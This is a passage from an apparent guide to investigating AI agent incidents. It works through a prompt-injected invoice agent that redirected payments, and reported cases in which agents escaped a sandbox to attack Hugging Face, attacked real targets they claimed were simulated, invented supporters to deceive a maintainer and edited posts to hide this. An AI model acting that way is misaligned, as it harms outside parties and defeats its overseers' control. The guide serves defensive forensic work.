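The zero needs an interval of its own, because no changes in 20 replays does not mean that the agent would never make one. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in 20 is (1 − *r*)^20. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

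```
1 − 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.168
```

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 17% without the attachment, and from about 41% to 85% with it. To bring the upper limit without the attachment below 1%, the investigator would need about 370 replays without a single change. That may be practical for a short run like this one, but the difference is already clear enough for most purposes.

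The comparison has a more serious flaw than its size: removing the attachment also removed the new account number, which appeared nowhere else. Without that number, the agent had nothing to change the record to, so a result of zero was close to guaranteed. A better control would be an ordinary-looking invoice that contains the new number but no instructions. If the agent also changed the account after reading that invoice, the planted instructions would not be needed to explain the change, and the wholesaler's problem would be that the agent trusts any account number on an invoice.

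The investigator should also repeat both sets without Sunday's note, to see whether the attachment needed its help.

### The limits of a replay

Even perfect replays measure only what the agent tends to do, whereas the insurer is asking about a single run. The two can differ widely. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into an outsider's system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. Anyone who judged the model by the original run alone would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

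The replays show that the attachment usually leads the invoice agent to make the change. They fit the original run well, and the agent's use of the exact number in the attachment strengthens the case that the attachment caused the change in that run.

All 40 replays also use the same reconstruction of the context, so if the investigator left out a retrieved document, it is missing from every replay. More replays would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The provider may also have changed something without changing the model's name.

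The point where a replay starts also affects the result. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript shortly before a harmful step. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A replay that starts late has the agent's earlier actions in its context, so it may reproduce misconduct that a fresh run would rarely reach. The wholesaler can start the replay from the arrival of the email because the run was short.

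The replay counts in the wholesaler's package are therefore an observation. An investigator who concludes that the attachment caused the change on 10 November should cite them together with the matching account number and the remaining doubt about the control.

### Questions for a study after an incident

After a serious incident, investigators often want to know a model's propensity, meaning how readily it acts in a certain way across different situations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason. It adds that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations.

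In AISI's incident, the possible benign reason was that Mythos 5 thought its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues divided this into three questions:

1. How consistently, and in what settings, did the model make false statements about the people it attacked?
2. How did those statements relate to its choice to attack?
3. Were they a reasonable inference from the information it had?

To answer the second question, they went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They had the harness summarise the run so far, then edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether attacking would do harm.

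After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every observed replay, even with 16 edits, so its statements about simulation explain its conduct poorly. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but any attack after such a clear prohibition is alarming.

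Anthropic's September assessment changed different elements and reached a similar conclusion. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Separately, Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's.

| Model | Element added to the transcript | Replays in which the model still acted |
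|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner refusing access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
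| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

When the replays included signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be real in 88% of them, up from about 11%, but carried on just as often. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission, which suggests a different remedy, such as a clear list of permitted systems in every prompt.

For the third question, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% as such in its reasoning. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but did not do so during the task.

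These comparisons changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July, it wrote that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

The third question also applies to the invoice case. Accepting Sunday's false approval was not a reasonable inference, because it came from an outside sender.

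### Anomaly detection on traces

Anomaly detection can alert a company to a departure from the baseline on the day it happens, by automatically flagging runs whose sequence of actions looks unusual or matches a known attack pattern. The base rate is again a problem, because attacks are rare and ordinary work is varied, so many of the flagged runs are likely to be false alarms.

In 2026 researchers tested a signature of poisoned memory that flags any case where an agent retrieves something from memory and then sends data out. In 289 successful attacks where the agent could reach its memory only through a logged tool call, the retrieval always came before the data was sent. But agents also consult their memory before sending ordinary emails, so the signature wrongly flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless cases across 13 models.

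If 100 of 10,000 emails were attacks, the detector would flag up to 100 attacks and about 2,445 harmless emails at the lowest of those error rates, so fewer than four in 100 alarms would be real. Checking whether the recipient was outside the company did not help, because that test flagged all 129 legitimate external emails. The researchers had recommended the signature as a first filter but withdrew that advice.

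An investigator can still use it to rule out causes. If an agent can reach its memory only through a logged tool call, and the log is complete and shows no such call, poisoned memory is an unlikely cause. This wouldn't work at the wholesaler, because the harness loads the memory file automatically, so there is no retrieval to log. Many of the 289 attacks were variations on the same scenarios. After allowing for that, the researchers could not show, even in the favourable setting, that exceptions were rarer than 10% in any of their eight test groups.

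For the invoice agent, a fixed rule would probably work better than a statistical detector, which would have only 12 earlier changes to learn from. The rule could flag any change of bank details that lacks a clerk's note of a phone call. It would have raised no alarms in the previous 90 days and one on 10 November. If the check ran immediately, that alarm would have come before the first payment.

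### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is in a replay or simulation may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It may act more recklessly if it infers that nothing around it is real, or behave better if it infers that somebody is testing its conduct.

Both effects are visible in the AISI experiments. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of the simulated exercises that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than its rate on real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays of the incident for the same reason. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be under test. Newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and attacked much less, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

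Anthropic had the same problem when it simulated its own incidents. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so these rates are probably higher than in normal use. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than any single rate, and the difference between 31% and 33% could easily be chance.

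More realistic tests can reduce the problem. UK AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company and compared the simulation's records with those of real coding work by AISI staff. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the two. This is encouraging for coding work, but a simulated hacking exercise is harder to disguise because real ones are also partly simulated.

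Some doubt will remain, but investigators should not use it to dismiss bad results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5, for example, wrote this while attacking a real person.

The wholesaler can make its replays more convincing by copying the real format and response times of the bank and the supplier database. It can also search the summarised reasoning for any mention of a test. Using the same stand-ins in both sets of replays gives some protection too. If the agent recognised a test, that could have lowered or raised the count of 13, but it could hardly have produced 13 changes in one set and none in the other unless the agent recognised the test from the attachment itself.

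## How is the impact assessed?

The wholesaler can now connect the loss of 48,000 euros to the attachment, but it doesn't know whether there was other damage. The agent had also saved false notes in its memory, and it kept working until Friday. In the impact assessment, investigators check for further damage and record what remains unknown.

### Tracing forwards

The investigator traced the causes by following the graph backwards from a payment, and finds the impact by following it forwards from everything the attacker controlled or obtained: compromised inputs, credentials and outputs.

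1. For each input or output, find every run, program and person that read it after it became harmful.
2. For each credential, list everything it allowed, then look for its use in the logs of the systems that accept it.
3. Add whatever those readers and uses produced to the starting list, and repeat.
4. Stop at an item if complete records show that nobody used it. If the records run out or lead into another organisation, mark the item as open.

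At the wholesaler, one starting point is Tuesday's note that the timber supplier had confirmed its new bank details. Two more sessions began before the company suspended the agent, on Wednesday and Thursday, and both loaded the note with the rest of the memory file. (The same search from Sunday's note adds Monday's session, which did no business with the timber supplier.)

On Wednesday the agent handled only other suppliers' invoices, and none of its tool calls involved the timber supplier. On Thursday it received a fourth timber invoice, for 12,000 euros, and ordered the bank to pay it into the attacker's account on 30 November. Blocking the agent on Friday did not cancel that order, because the bank had already accepted it. The investigator found the order the following week, and the accounts manager cancelled it before the payment was made.

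Copies of files can spread beyond any system the investigator controls. SC Media reported that an outside security firm retrieved 510 of 544 objects from the two public repositories where OpenAI's agents had stored files, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. Anyone else could have retrieved them too, so deleting the repositories would not have undone the disclosure.

### Six grades of contact

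For each system or file the search finds, the assessment should state what kind of contact the evidence supports. The Hugging Face examples below come from OpenAI's final report of 26 August 2026, except for the refused operations and the database, which Dubach reports.

| Grade | Meaning | At Hugging Face | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | A credential or network route allowed access | About 54 destinations that a stolen credential let an agent list | All 340 supplier records and the accounts mailbox |
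| Attempted | Somebody tried, successfully or not | 84 operations that access controls refused | No failed attempts in the transcripts |
| Reached | A system accepted a login or ran a command | 41 workers (programs that process datasets) | The supplier database and the bank |
| Read | Contents came back | An internal database | The timber supplier's record |
| Changed | Contents were different afterwards | A private code repository, in a draft that nobody merged | One supplier record and the memory file |
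| Copied | Contents left the system | Four private code repositories | Nothing found in outgoing email |

An agent can skip grades, for example by overwriting a file without reading it. Counts also need a unit. noze reports that the agents kept programs running on eleven nodes (machines in a cluster), while OpenAI counts 41 workers. Both numbers can be right, because one node can run several workers.

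### Access, use and harm

Access, use and harm need separate findings, because each can occur without the next. Tuesday's payments caused harm. Wednesday's session had access to the false note but apparently didn't use it. Thursday's session used the note, or at least the false account number, but the company cancelled the payment before it did any harm.

The same distinction applies to the outside accounts that OpenAI's agents entered. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported four accounts on four services. The agents relayed traffic through one and stored data in another. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI found played no part in compromising Hugging Face. Reporting only the total of four compromised accounts would be accurate but would leave out this difference.

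Investigators also have to assess the harm to each party. The bank reversed the payment of 18,000 euros, so the wholesaler lost 30,000 euros plus the cost of the investigation. The damage to its systems was minor, since staff can correct one record and a memory file. The timber supplier waited longer for 48,000 euros, and if that delayed its employees' wages, they were harmed too. Investigators would have to ask the supplier about this, because no log would record it.

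### What "no evidence of" means

A finding of "no evidence of data theft" is useful only if the relevant logs existed, someone searched them, and the search could have detected a theft. At Hugging Face, a plain scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, according to noze, because the agents had encrypted the data they sent out. Investigators found the rest only after reproducing the encryption key, and until then they could truthfully have reported no evidence that those secrets were stolen.

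The assessment should use "not found" when a search found nothing and "not examinable" when no search was possible, rather than "unknown", which could mean either.

| Finding | When to use it | Wording for the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A record that the agent could not alter contains the event, or independent records agree | "The bank's records contain three transfers to the new account, totalling 48,000 euros." |
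| Probable | The evidence fits better than any rival explanation, but one link is an inference | "The false note probably influenced Thursday's payment order. The session loaded the note, but the changed supplier record alone could explain the order." |
| Not found | The records cover the period, and the search could have found the event | "We searched the mail server's log of outgoing messages from 8 to 13 November and found none to an unfamiliar address." |
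| Not examinable | No record exists, or investigators cannot get it | "The supplier database does not log reads. We cannot tell whether anyone else used the service account to look up other suppliers." |

Each "not found" result should list the logs searched, the dates covered and the search method. For instance, if investigators find no sign that the agent sent data out by email, it might still have sent data by another route.

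### How the Hugging Face findings changed

The account of what happened to Hugging Face changed considerably in six weeks.

| Subject | 16 July | 27 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Assessment unfinished | Five datasets, and records of search queries | Private rows and archives, some of them copied to public repositories |
| Internal systems | Limited datasets and several credentials | A database, service credentials and server clusters | Commands on 41 workers, full control of at least one node |
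| Source code | Supply chain "verified clean" | Write access, but no unauthorised change shipped | Four private repositories downloaded, one modified in an unmerged draft |
| Other organisations | None mentioned | An outside sandbox that served as a launchpad | The sandbox, and an account on a storage service |

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had not finished checking for effects on customers and partners. That was appropriate, since the intrusion had ended only three days earlier. The same notice described the supply chain as "verified clean", which was true in the narrow sense that the company had checked its container images and published packages. A hurried reader could still have taken it to mean that the agents never reached the source code.

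The 27 July summary that Schneier quotes limits the affected customer content to five datasets. Dubach warns that this figure does not measure the whole intrusion. For example, the agents also obtained one secret object that contained 136 keys.

Some claims became weaker as the evidence improved. Elastic, a security software company, repeated an early claim that the five datasets contained challenge solutions from the test the agents were taking and from a related test. Hugging Face later wrote only that the names and files suggest a connection. Its investigators had apparently inferred what the datasets contained.

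OpenAI's August report added details from the agents' side. One agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another used a forged token to take a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. OpenAI does not state whether these files belong to the five datasets, so an assessor should not simply add them to that count.

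The two companies also differ on the server clusters. noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline describes a stolen credential that gave administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and the creation of a privileged program in another. noze may be listing what the credential made reachable, while OpenAI may be listing what it could confirm that agents did.

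The negative findings are just as specific. Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit, workflow change, image or package that shipped, though this does not rule out that an agent modified a repository in a draft. It also found no database writes from the nodes it examined and no bulk extraction, but OpenAI reports that an agent's script uploaded limited database results to a public dataset. OpenAI found no evidence that the storage service was affected beyond the use of one customer's account. This finding is harder to weigh because OpenAI does not state which of the service's logs it could check.

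### Severity scales

A severity rating condenses the findings so that people can compare incidents or decide who needs to act. One of the main public scales is in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates impacts from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It builds on a taxonomy of harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a version of the scale with concrete thresholds for each level.

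Laws use cut-offs instead of grades. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares several laws and proposes a sequence of eight tests for deciding whether an incident needs an international response.

| Scheme | Result | Examples of what reaches the threshold | Does unrealised harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Tracker | 1 to 5 in each of ten harm categories | Level 4: a loss of 100 million dollars, or a privacy breach affecting over a million people | No |
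| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes or no | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Yes or no | Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as over a billion dollars of property damage | Only in certain cases where a model deceives its developer |
| DORA, the EU's rules for digital resilience in finance | Thresholds on several measures | Over 100,000 clients, over 24 hours or over 100,000 euros | Not under these thresholds |
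| Gomez and colleagues' proposal | Escalate, alert or discard | Level 4 harm that spreads across borders, or loss of developer control | Yes |

The tracker and the proposal give very different results for the Hugging Face intrusion. On the tracker's scale, the intrusion would score 3 or lower in every category, because no confirmed finding comes near level 4. The customer content involved was five datasets, no national infrastructure failed, and Hugging Face's summary contains no estimate of financial loss.

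Under the proposal, the incident passes the first test because AI clearly caused it, and the second test does not exclude it. The third test calls for immediate escalation if the developer lost control of the model, whatever the harm. That probably applies here, because OpenAI's agents had left their sandbox and were attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge. An assessor might object that OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it noticed them. If that objection holds, the incident would still reach the near-miss test and lead to at least an alert, because the flaw in Artifactory could have affected other companies.

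The low score and the high alert can both be right, because the tracker's score measures damage and the proposal's alert level determines who should be told. A package that reports one rating should state which scale it uses and what the scale is for.

Arithmetic on harm ratings can also be misleading. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses incident data with 30 ratings per incident, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm for each of ten kinds of harm. The paper notes that the ratings only rank severity, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. An average of the 30 ratings would therefore mean little. The AI Incident Database's description of the same ten-category scale also does not claim that a given level is equally bad in different categories.

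The AI Incident Tracker uses language models to rate incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such ratings can cluster in a narrow band of the scale, so two incidents with the same score may be less alike than they seem.

Scales for society as a whole are also of little use to a small company. The wholesaler's loss of 30,000 euros would be far below every financial threshold in the table, but it could still equal a year's profit. The wholesaler's package should state the loss and compare it with the company's finances.

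### Harm that resists counting

The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 harmed people in ways that no financial threshold measures. According to the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler's account of the institute's preliminary report of 4 August, the agent invented supporters to pressure an open-source maintainer and messaged other people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. After a human reviewer challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless. GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended the agent's account and helped the institute remove the material and notify the affected users.

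The agent had already deceived people when the maintainer refused the code, but a technical assessment could record the incident as just a failed attempt. Investigators can divide the people involved into those the agent contacted, those who believed it, those who acted on what it told them and those who suffered a loss. They can usually identify only the first group from logs. To identify the others, they have to ask the people involved, some of whom will not know they were deceived until someone tells them.

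Numbers also leave out much of what matters here. A maintainer who has dealt with invented supporters may trust real volunteers less, which could harm the project for years. The best record is probably a short description of what each person was led to believe, what they did and whether anyone has since told them the truth.

Existing scales handle distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity poorly. Gomez and colleagues tested their proposed scale on ten cases, including a large number of sexualised fake images and psychological harm from chatbots. Neither of these two cases reached level 4 in any category, because the descriptions of the levels do not cover such harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores.

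The researchers nevertheless report that both cases passed the severity test, which requires level 4, once they assessed many small harms together. This is hard to reconcile with the individual scores, unless the assessors used their own judgement instead of the scale. The researchers also suggest adjusting severity for how vulnerable the affected people are. For example, a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis.

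### Near misses and potential harm

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include such events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* contrasts the AI Incident Database, which includes near harm, with the OECD and the EU AI Act, which require actual harm. The paper finds no widely adopted systems for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk fields have them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine such systems in safety-critical industries for lessons on near-miss reporting.

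There is a good case for letting potential harm raise an incident's severity, because actual harm may be low only by luck. In one of Gomez and colleagues' cases, security researchers opened an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored 2 to 3, but the harm that could have occurred if an attacker had found the database first scored 4 to 5.

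The argument against rating potential harm is that it has no natural limit. Almost any intrusion could have been a catastrophe if enough other things had gone wrong, so an imaginative assessor could rate everything at 5. Potential harm also depends on assumptions that assessors may not share, which makes incidents harder to compare.

The simplest solution is to rate actual and potential harm separately and to name whatever prevented the worse outcome. The proposal by Gomez and colleagues is similar in that a near miss leads to an alert unless another test calls for escalation. To keep the rating of potential harm realistic, an assessor can count only outcomes that were one or two ordinary steps away from what happened.

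It matters whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm, because a safeguard that worked is more likely to prevent it again. Hugging Face's access controls refused 84 operations, which is evidence that they worked. OpenAI's systems, however, could have automatically fetched and run the agent's false container image from OpenAI's Artifactory if they had created or restarted a suitable test container. Apparently this never happened, but OpenAI does not credit any safeguard with preventing it.

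Assessing potential harm is also most informative early, while there is still time to act. When OpenAI's responders found the message board on 27 June, the agents had done little visible damage, so a severity rating based on actual harm would have supported letting the run continue. OpenAI's planned escalation rules will instead base severity on behaviour, such as attempts to get around a boundary.

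For the fourth timber payment, the wholesaler would record an actual loss of zero and a potential loss of 12,000 euros. The wholesaler should also note that the investigator's search caught the payment, because none of the company's routine controls would have stopped it on 30 November.

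## How is the package itself controlled as evidence?

The IT lead, who installed the invoice agent, and the accounts manager, who approved it, collected eight of the nine raw items in the wholesaler's manifest. An insurer could reasonably suspect either of them of altering the evidence. The wholesaler therefore needs controls that let the insurer check the files without trusting the people who copied them.

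### One transcript from collection to deletion

The table follows item 2, the transcript of the agent's run on 10 November.

| Step | In the invoice case | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The copying program computes the transcript's hash on 13 November | Nobody could detect a later edit |
| Manifest entry | The IT lead enters the source, time, collector and hash | The file could come from another run |
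| Signature | The IT lead and the database administrator each sign the manifest with a private key | Somebody could replace the file and the manifest together |
| Trusted timestamp | An outside service signs the manifest's hash and the time | The company could write a new manifest in December and date it 13 November |
| Write-once storage | Two copies go into storage that blocks changes and deletion until a set date | An administrator could overwrite the original |
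| Working copy | The investigator copies the file, checks the hash and analyses only the copy | Opening or converting the original could alter it |
| Access log | The storage system logs who opened the file and when | Nobody could trace a leak |
| Transfer | The insurer's expert receives a copy, and both sides compute its hash | The two sides could end up arguing about different files |
| Retention | The company sets a review date of 30 November 2029 | A routine clean-up could delete the file, or it could stay forever |
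| Deletion | Two people approve it, and the company keeps the hash and a note of the deletion | Nobody could distinguish deletion from loss |

Hashing is harder if the agent is still running, because a file may change while it is being copied. AgentDFIR computes the hash from the same bytes it saves, and detects files that changed while it was reading them.

RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines the usual format for trusted timestamps. The company sends a timestamping service only a hash of the manifest, so the service never receives the transcript. The service returns a signed token that contains the hash and the time. The token shows that the manifest existed by 13 November. It doesn't show whether the transcript was changed in the three days between the payments and the copy, when the agent or the IT lead could have edited it.

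After deleting the transcript, the company can use the hash to check whether a copy that a former employee produces in 2031 is the same file.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The custody log needs protection too, since someone who opened a file without permission might want to change the entry. A hash chain provides it by including each entry's predecessor in its hash:

```
h(i) = H( h(i−1) || e(i) )
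```

Here *e(i)* is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and || joins the two pieces. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, *h(0)*.

A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's clock time as a number, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. It does not use the rest of the entry. The starting hash is 0.

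| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 13 November, 10:34: IT lead stores the transcript | 1034 | 7 × 0 + 1034 = 1034 | 37 |
| 2. 16 November, 09:10: IT lead opens the stored original | 910 | 7 × 37 + 910 = 1169 | 172 |
| 3. 17 November, 11:00: investigator takes a working copy | 1100 | 7 × 172 + 1100 = 2304 | 310 |

Suppose the IT lead had permission to open the file only from noon on 16 November, and later changes the logged time from 09:10 to 12:10. The second hash should now be 472, but the log still contains 172, so the check fails. If the IT lead also replaces 172 with 472, the third hash should be 416, but the log contains 310, so the check still fails.

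The toy function is too weak for real use. Changing 09:10 to 19:07 would pass the check, because 1907 and 910 leave the same remainder. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

Even with SHA-256, someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash after the edit. The chain 37, 472, 416 is consistent. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log an operator runs in its own systems may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator.

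The remedy is an outside anchor, a copy of the latest hash held by someone the editor cannot influence. If the wholesaler had sent 310 to its insurer on 17 November, a chain ending in 416 would expose the rewrite. A timestamping service or a public log would also work. Some systems publish the hash on a blockchain, which seems unnecessary for a furniture wholesaler. How often the company sends a hash matters more than which of these it uses, because anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor.

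The idea is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system that seals the complete record of an agent run, credits the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta with linked timestamps. It also credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method that protects log entries written before an intruder takes over the computer. This method would be useful against agents like OpenAI's, which gained administrator rights on the server that held their messages.

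### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. The agent's memory note has a matching hash even though its contents are false.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain missed them because it protected whatever the harness wrote, including the fabrications, and an action that never entered the log changes no hash or signature. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which chains and anchors agents' logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

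*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also notes that it takes more evidence to show that an agent stayed within its permissions than to show that it exceeded them, which affects how the wholesaler words its findings. To show a violation, an investigator may need only one authenticated action and a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do. Showing compliance requires independent records that would have captured any violation, and signing cannot replace those records.

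### Who controls the package

Each package needs a named owner who approves access, maintains the manifest and decides when to close the case. At the wholesaler, the finance director would be a reasonable choice if they had no part in deploying the agent. The storage system should log the owner's access too, and somebody else should review that log.

The investigator should not belong to the team whose decisions are in question. But in a small company, the IT lead may be the only person who can copy a server's files at short notice, and the evidence could disappear before an outsider arrives. In that case, the IT lead can make the copies while a second person watches and signs the manifest. The outside investigator can then get some records directly, such as the transfer records from the bank and the usage record from the model provider, and compare them with the staff's copies.

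After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's outside lawyers hired specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and outside advisers validated key findings. An internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also reviewed the investigation. These reviews make a careless or self-serving conclusion less likely, although OpenAI still held the original evidence.

Requests for access should name the person, the items, the purpose and an end date. The insurer's expert probably needs the transcript and the bank's records, but not the whole accounts mailbox.

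Each change to the findings should create a new version, with a note of who made the change and why. The notes should also cover analysis by AI systems, including the prompts. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a US case in which a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's AI prompts, though the order is on hold pending review. In another case, an expert for the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during a deposition, although the court had not ordered it. The history included a request to show how 3M was "0% at fault". Investigators should expect the other side to read any leading questions they ask a model.

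### Legal hold and closure

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that may matter in a dispute. Companies usually address it to employees, but in an agent incident software does most of the deleting. The hold therefore has to name the systems and settings that delete data, such as the harness's daily log clean-up. Someone should turn that clean-up off, then check the next day that the previous day's log still exists.

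A hold can conflict with privacy rules, because the package contains employees' email. EU data protection law lets a company refuse an erasure request when it needs the data for a legal claim, but that does not justify keeping the entire mailbox indefinitely. The owner should review the hold at fixed intervals and release items that are no longer needed.

Closing the investigation is a separate decision from deleting the package. The wholesaler could require the following before it closes the case:

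- All hashes still match, and every entry in the list of gaps has an outcome, even if it is "permanently lost".
- Someone other than the author has checked each finding against the items it cites.
- Staff have replaced exposed credentials and corrected the supplier record and the agent's memory.
- The search for further harm has no open branch that the company could still follow.
- The owner has accounted for every copy outside the company.

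The fourth condition would have kept the case open after the first Friday, when a payment of 12,000 euros to the attacker was still pending at the bank. If new evidence arrives after closure, the owner can reopen the case and add new versions without altering the old ones.

### Evidence that keeps changing

An agent's memory has no single authentic version to seal, so the best an investigator can do is take a dated snapshot and label it with the time it represents. Item 4 is the memory file "as it stood on 13 November", and a reconstruction of the file as it stood on 10 November would be a separate, derived item. Any later snapshot gets its own number and hash, because replacing item 4 with it would destroy evidence of what changed.

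A retrieval store takes more care to copy, because the documents alone do not preserve how the agent searched them. The snapshot should include the index, the search settings and the version of the model that converts text into searchable numbers. Staff should pause updates while copying, or the snapshot may contain an index that does not match the documents.

For a hosted model, customers can preserve only its outputs and whatever the provider tells them about it. They can ask the provider to keep that version of the model available and to confirm the request in writing. However, Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that contracts with AI vendors may not mention cooperation with forensic investigations.

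Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider chain of custody for items that keep changing an unsolved problem. Snapshots reduce the problem, but they don't protect the items between the incident and the first snapshot.

### Preserving a model's weights

A developer that holds the weights can preserve the model itself, but if the model broke into another company, it is dangerous to leave it where staff or other agents can run it. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. It moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

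Rekeying changes the encrypted file, and therefore its hash, even though the weights inside stay the same. The developer should record the hash of the unencrypted weights before rekeying and check it again afterward. It should also save the access logs of the original locations before removing anything, since these logs may show who or what copied the model.

Restricted storage of the model's weights should still allow later testing. Two people could approve each use, for a stated experiment on an isolated machine, with the weights' hash checked before and after. The developer also has to keep the harness, system prompt and sampling settings, because the weights alone will not reproduce the agent's behaviour.

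### Hazards inside the package

A forensic package can cause a second incident if investigators handle it like ordinary documents. The files that OpenAI's responders preserved contained Hugging Face credentials, and leftover key material in a cache had already let later agents regain administrator access. Investigators should have every credential in the evidence replaced and still keep the originals encrypted.

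Credentials can also be useful evidence. The two companies discovered that they were tracking the same theft by comparing credentials. Investigators can often make such a comparison by exchanging hashes instead of the credentials themselves. This is safe for long random tokens but not for ordinary passwords, which an attacker could find by hashing millions of guesses.

Exploit code is dangerous until the affected companies have fixed the flaw, but some outsiders still need it. For example, JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws that the agents had found and to check its patches. Investigators should send the code in an encrypted file, which also stops antivirus software from detecting it and deleting part of the evidence. They should run it only on an isolated machine. AgentDFIR never runs suspect programs, even to find out their version.

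Planted instructions are the most unusual hazard, because text that took control of one agent may also take control of the agent that analyses the evidence. The attachment at the wholesaler might contain an instruction for any AI reader to describe the file as a normal invoice. AgentDFIR's rule is that model text is "data, never instructions". An ordinary program can follow that rule reliably, but a language model receives its own instructions and the evidence as one stream of text and may confuse the two.

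Labelling the evidence as untrusted reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it. It is safer to give the analysis model no credentials or network access beyond what it needs to run, so that a successful injection can corrupt only its report. A person should then check the report's main claims against the original lines. Before the analysis, the investigator can test the setup with a harmless planted instruction, such as a request to end the report with a particular word.

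Terminal windows have a similar weakness, because control codes in a log can change what the screen displays. AgentDFIR neutralises these codes and invisible characters in what it shows, but leaves the stored originals unchanged. It is right to keep the originals, because invisible characters may be what hid the instructions from the accounts staff.

### Redacted copies

The personal data in a package is a reason to share redacted copies. A redacted transcript is a new file with a different hash, so it needs its own manifest entry. The entry should give the original's hash, who made the redactions and the reason for each. Covering text with black marks is not enough if the words remain in the file.

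The insurer still has to trust that the wholesaler removed only what it says it removed. A neutral expert could compare the copy with the sealed original. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, offers another solution if the investigator builds it when collecting the file:

1. Add a secret random number, called a salt, to each line of the transcript and hash the result.
2. Hash these hashes together in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one hash remains.
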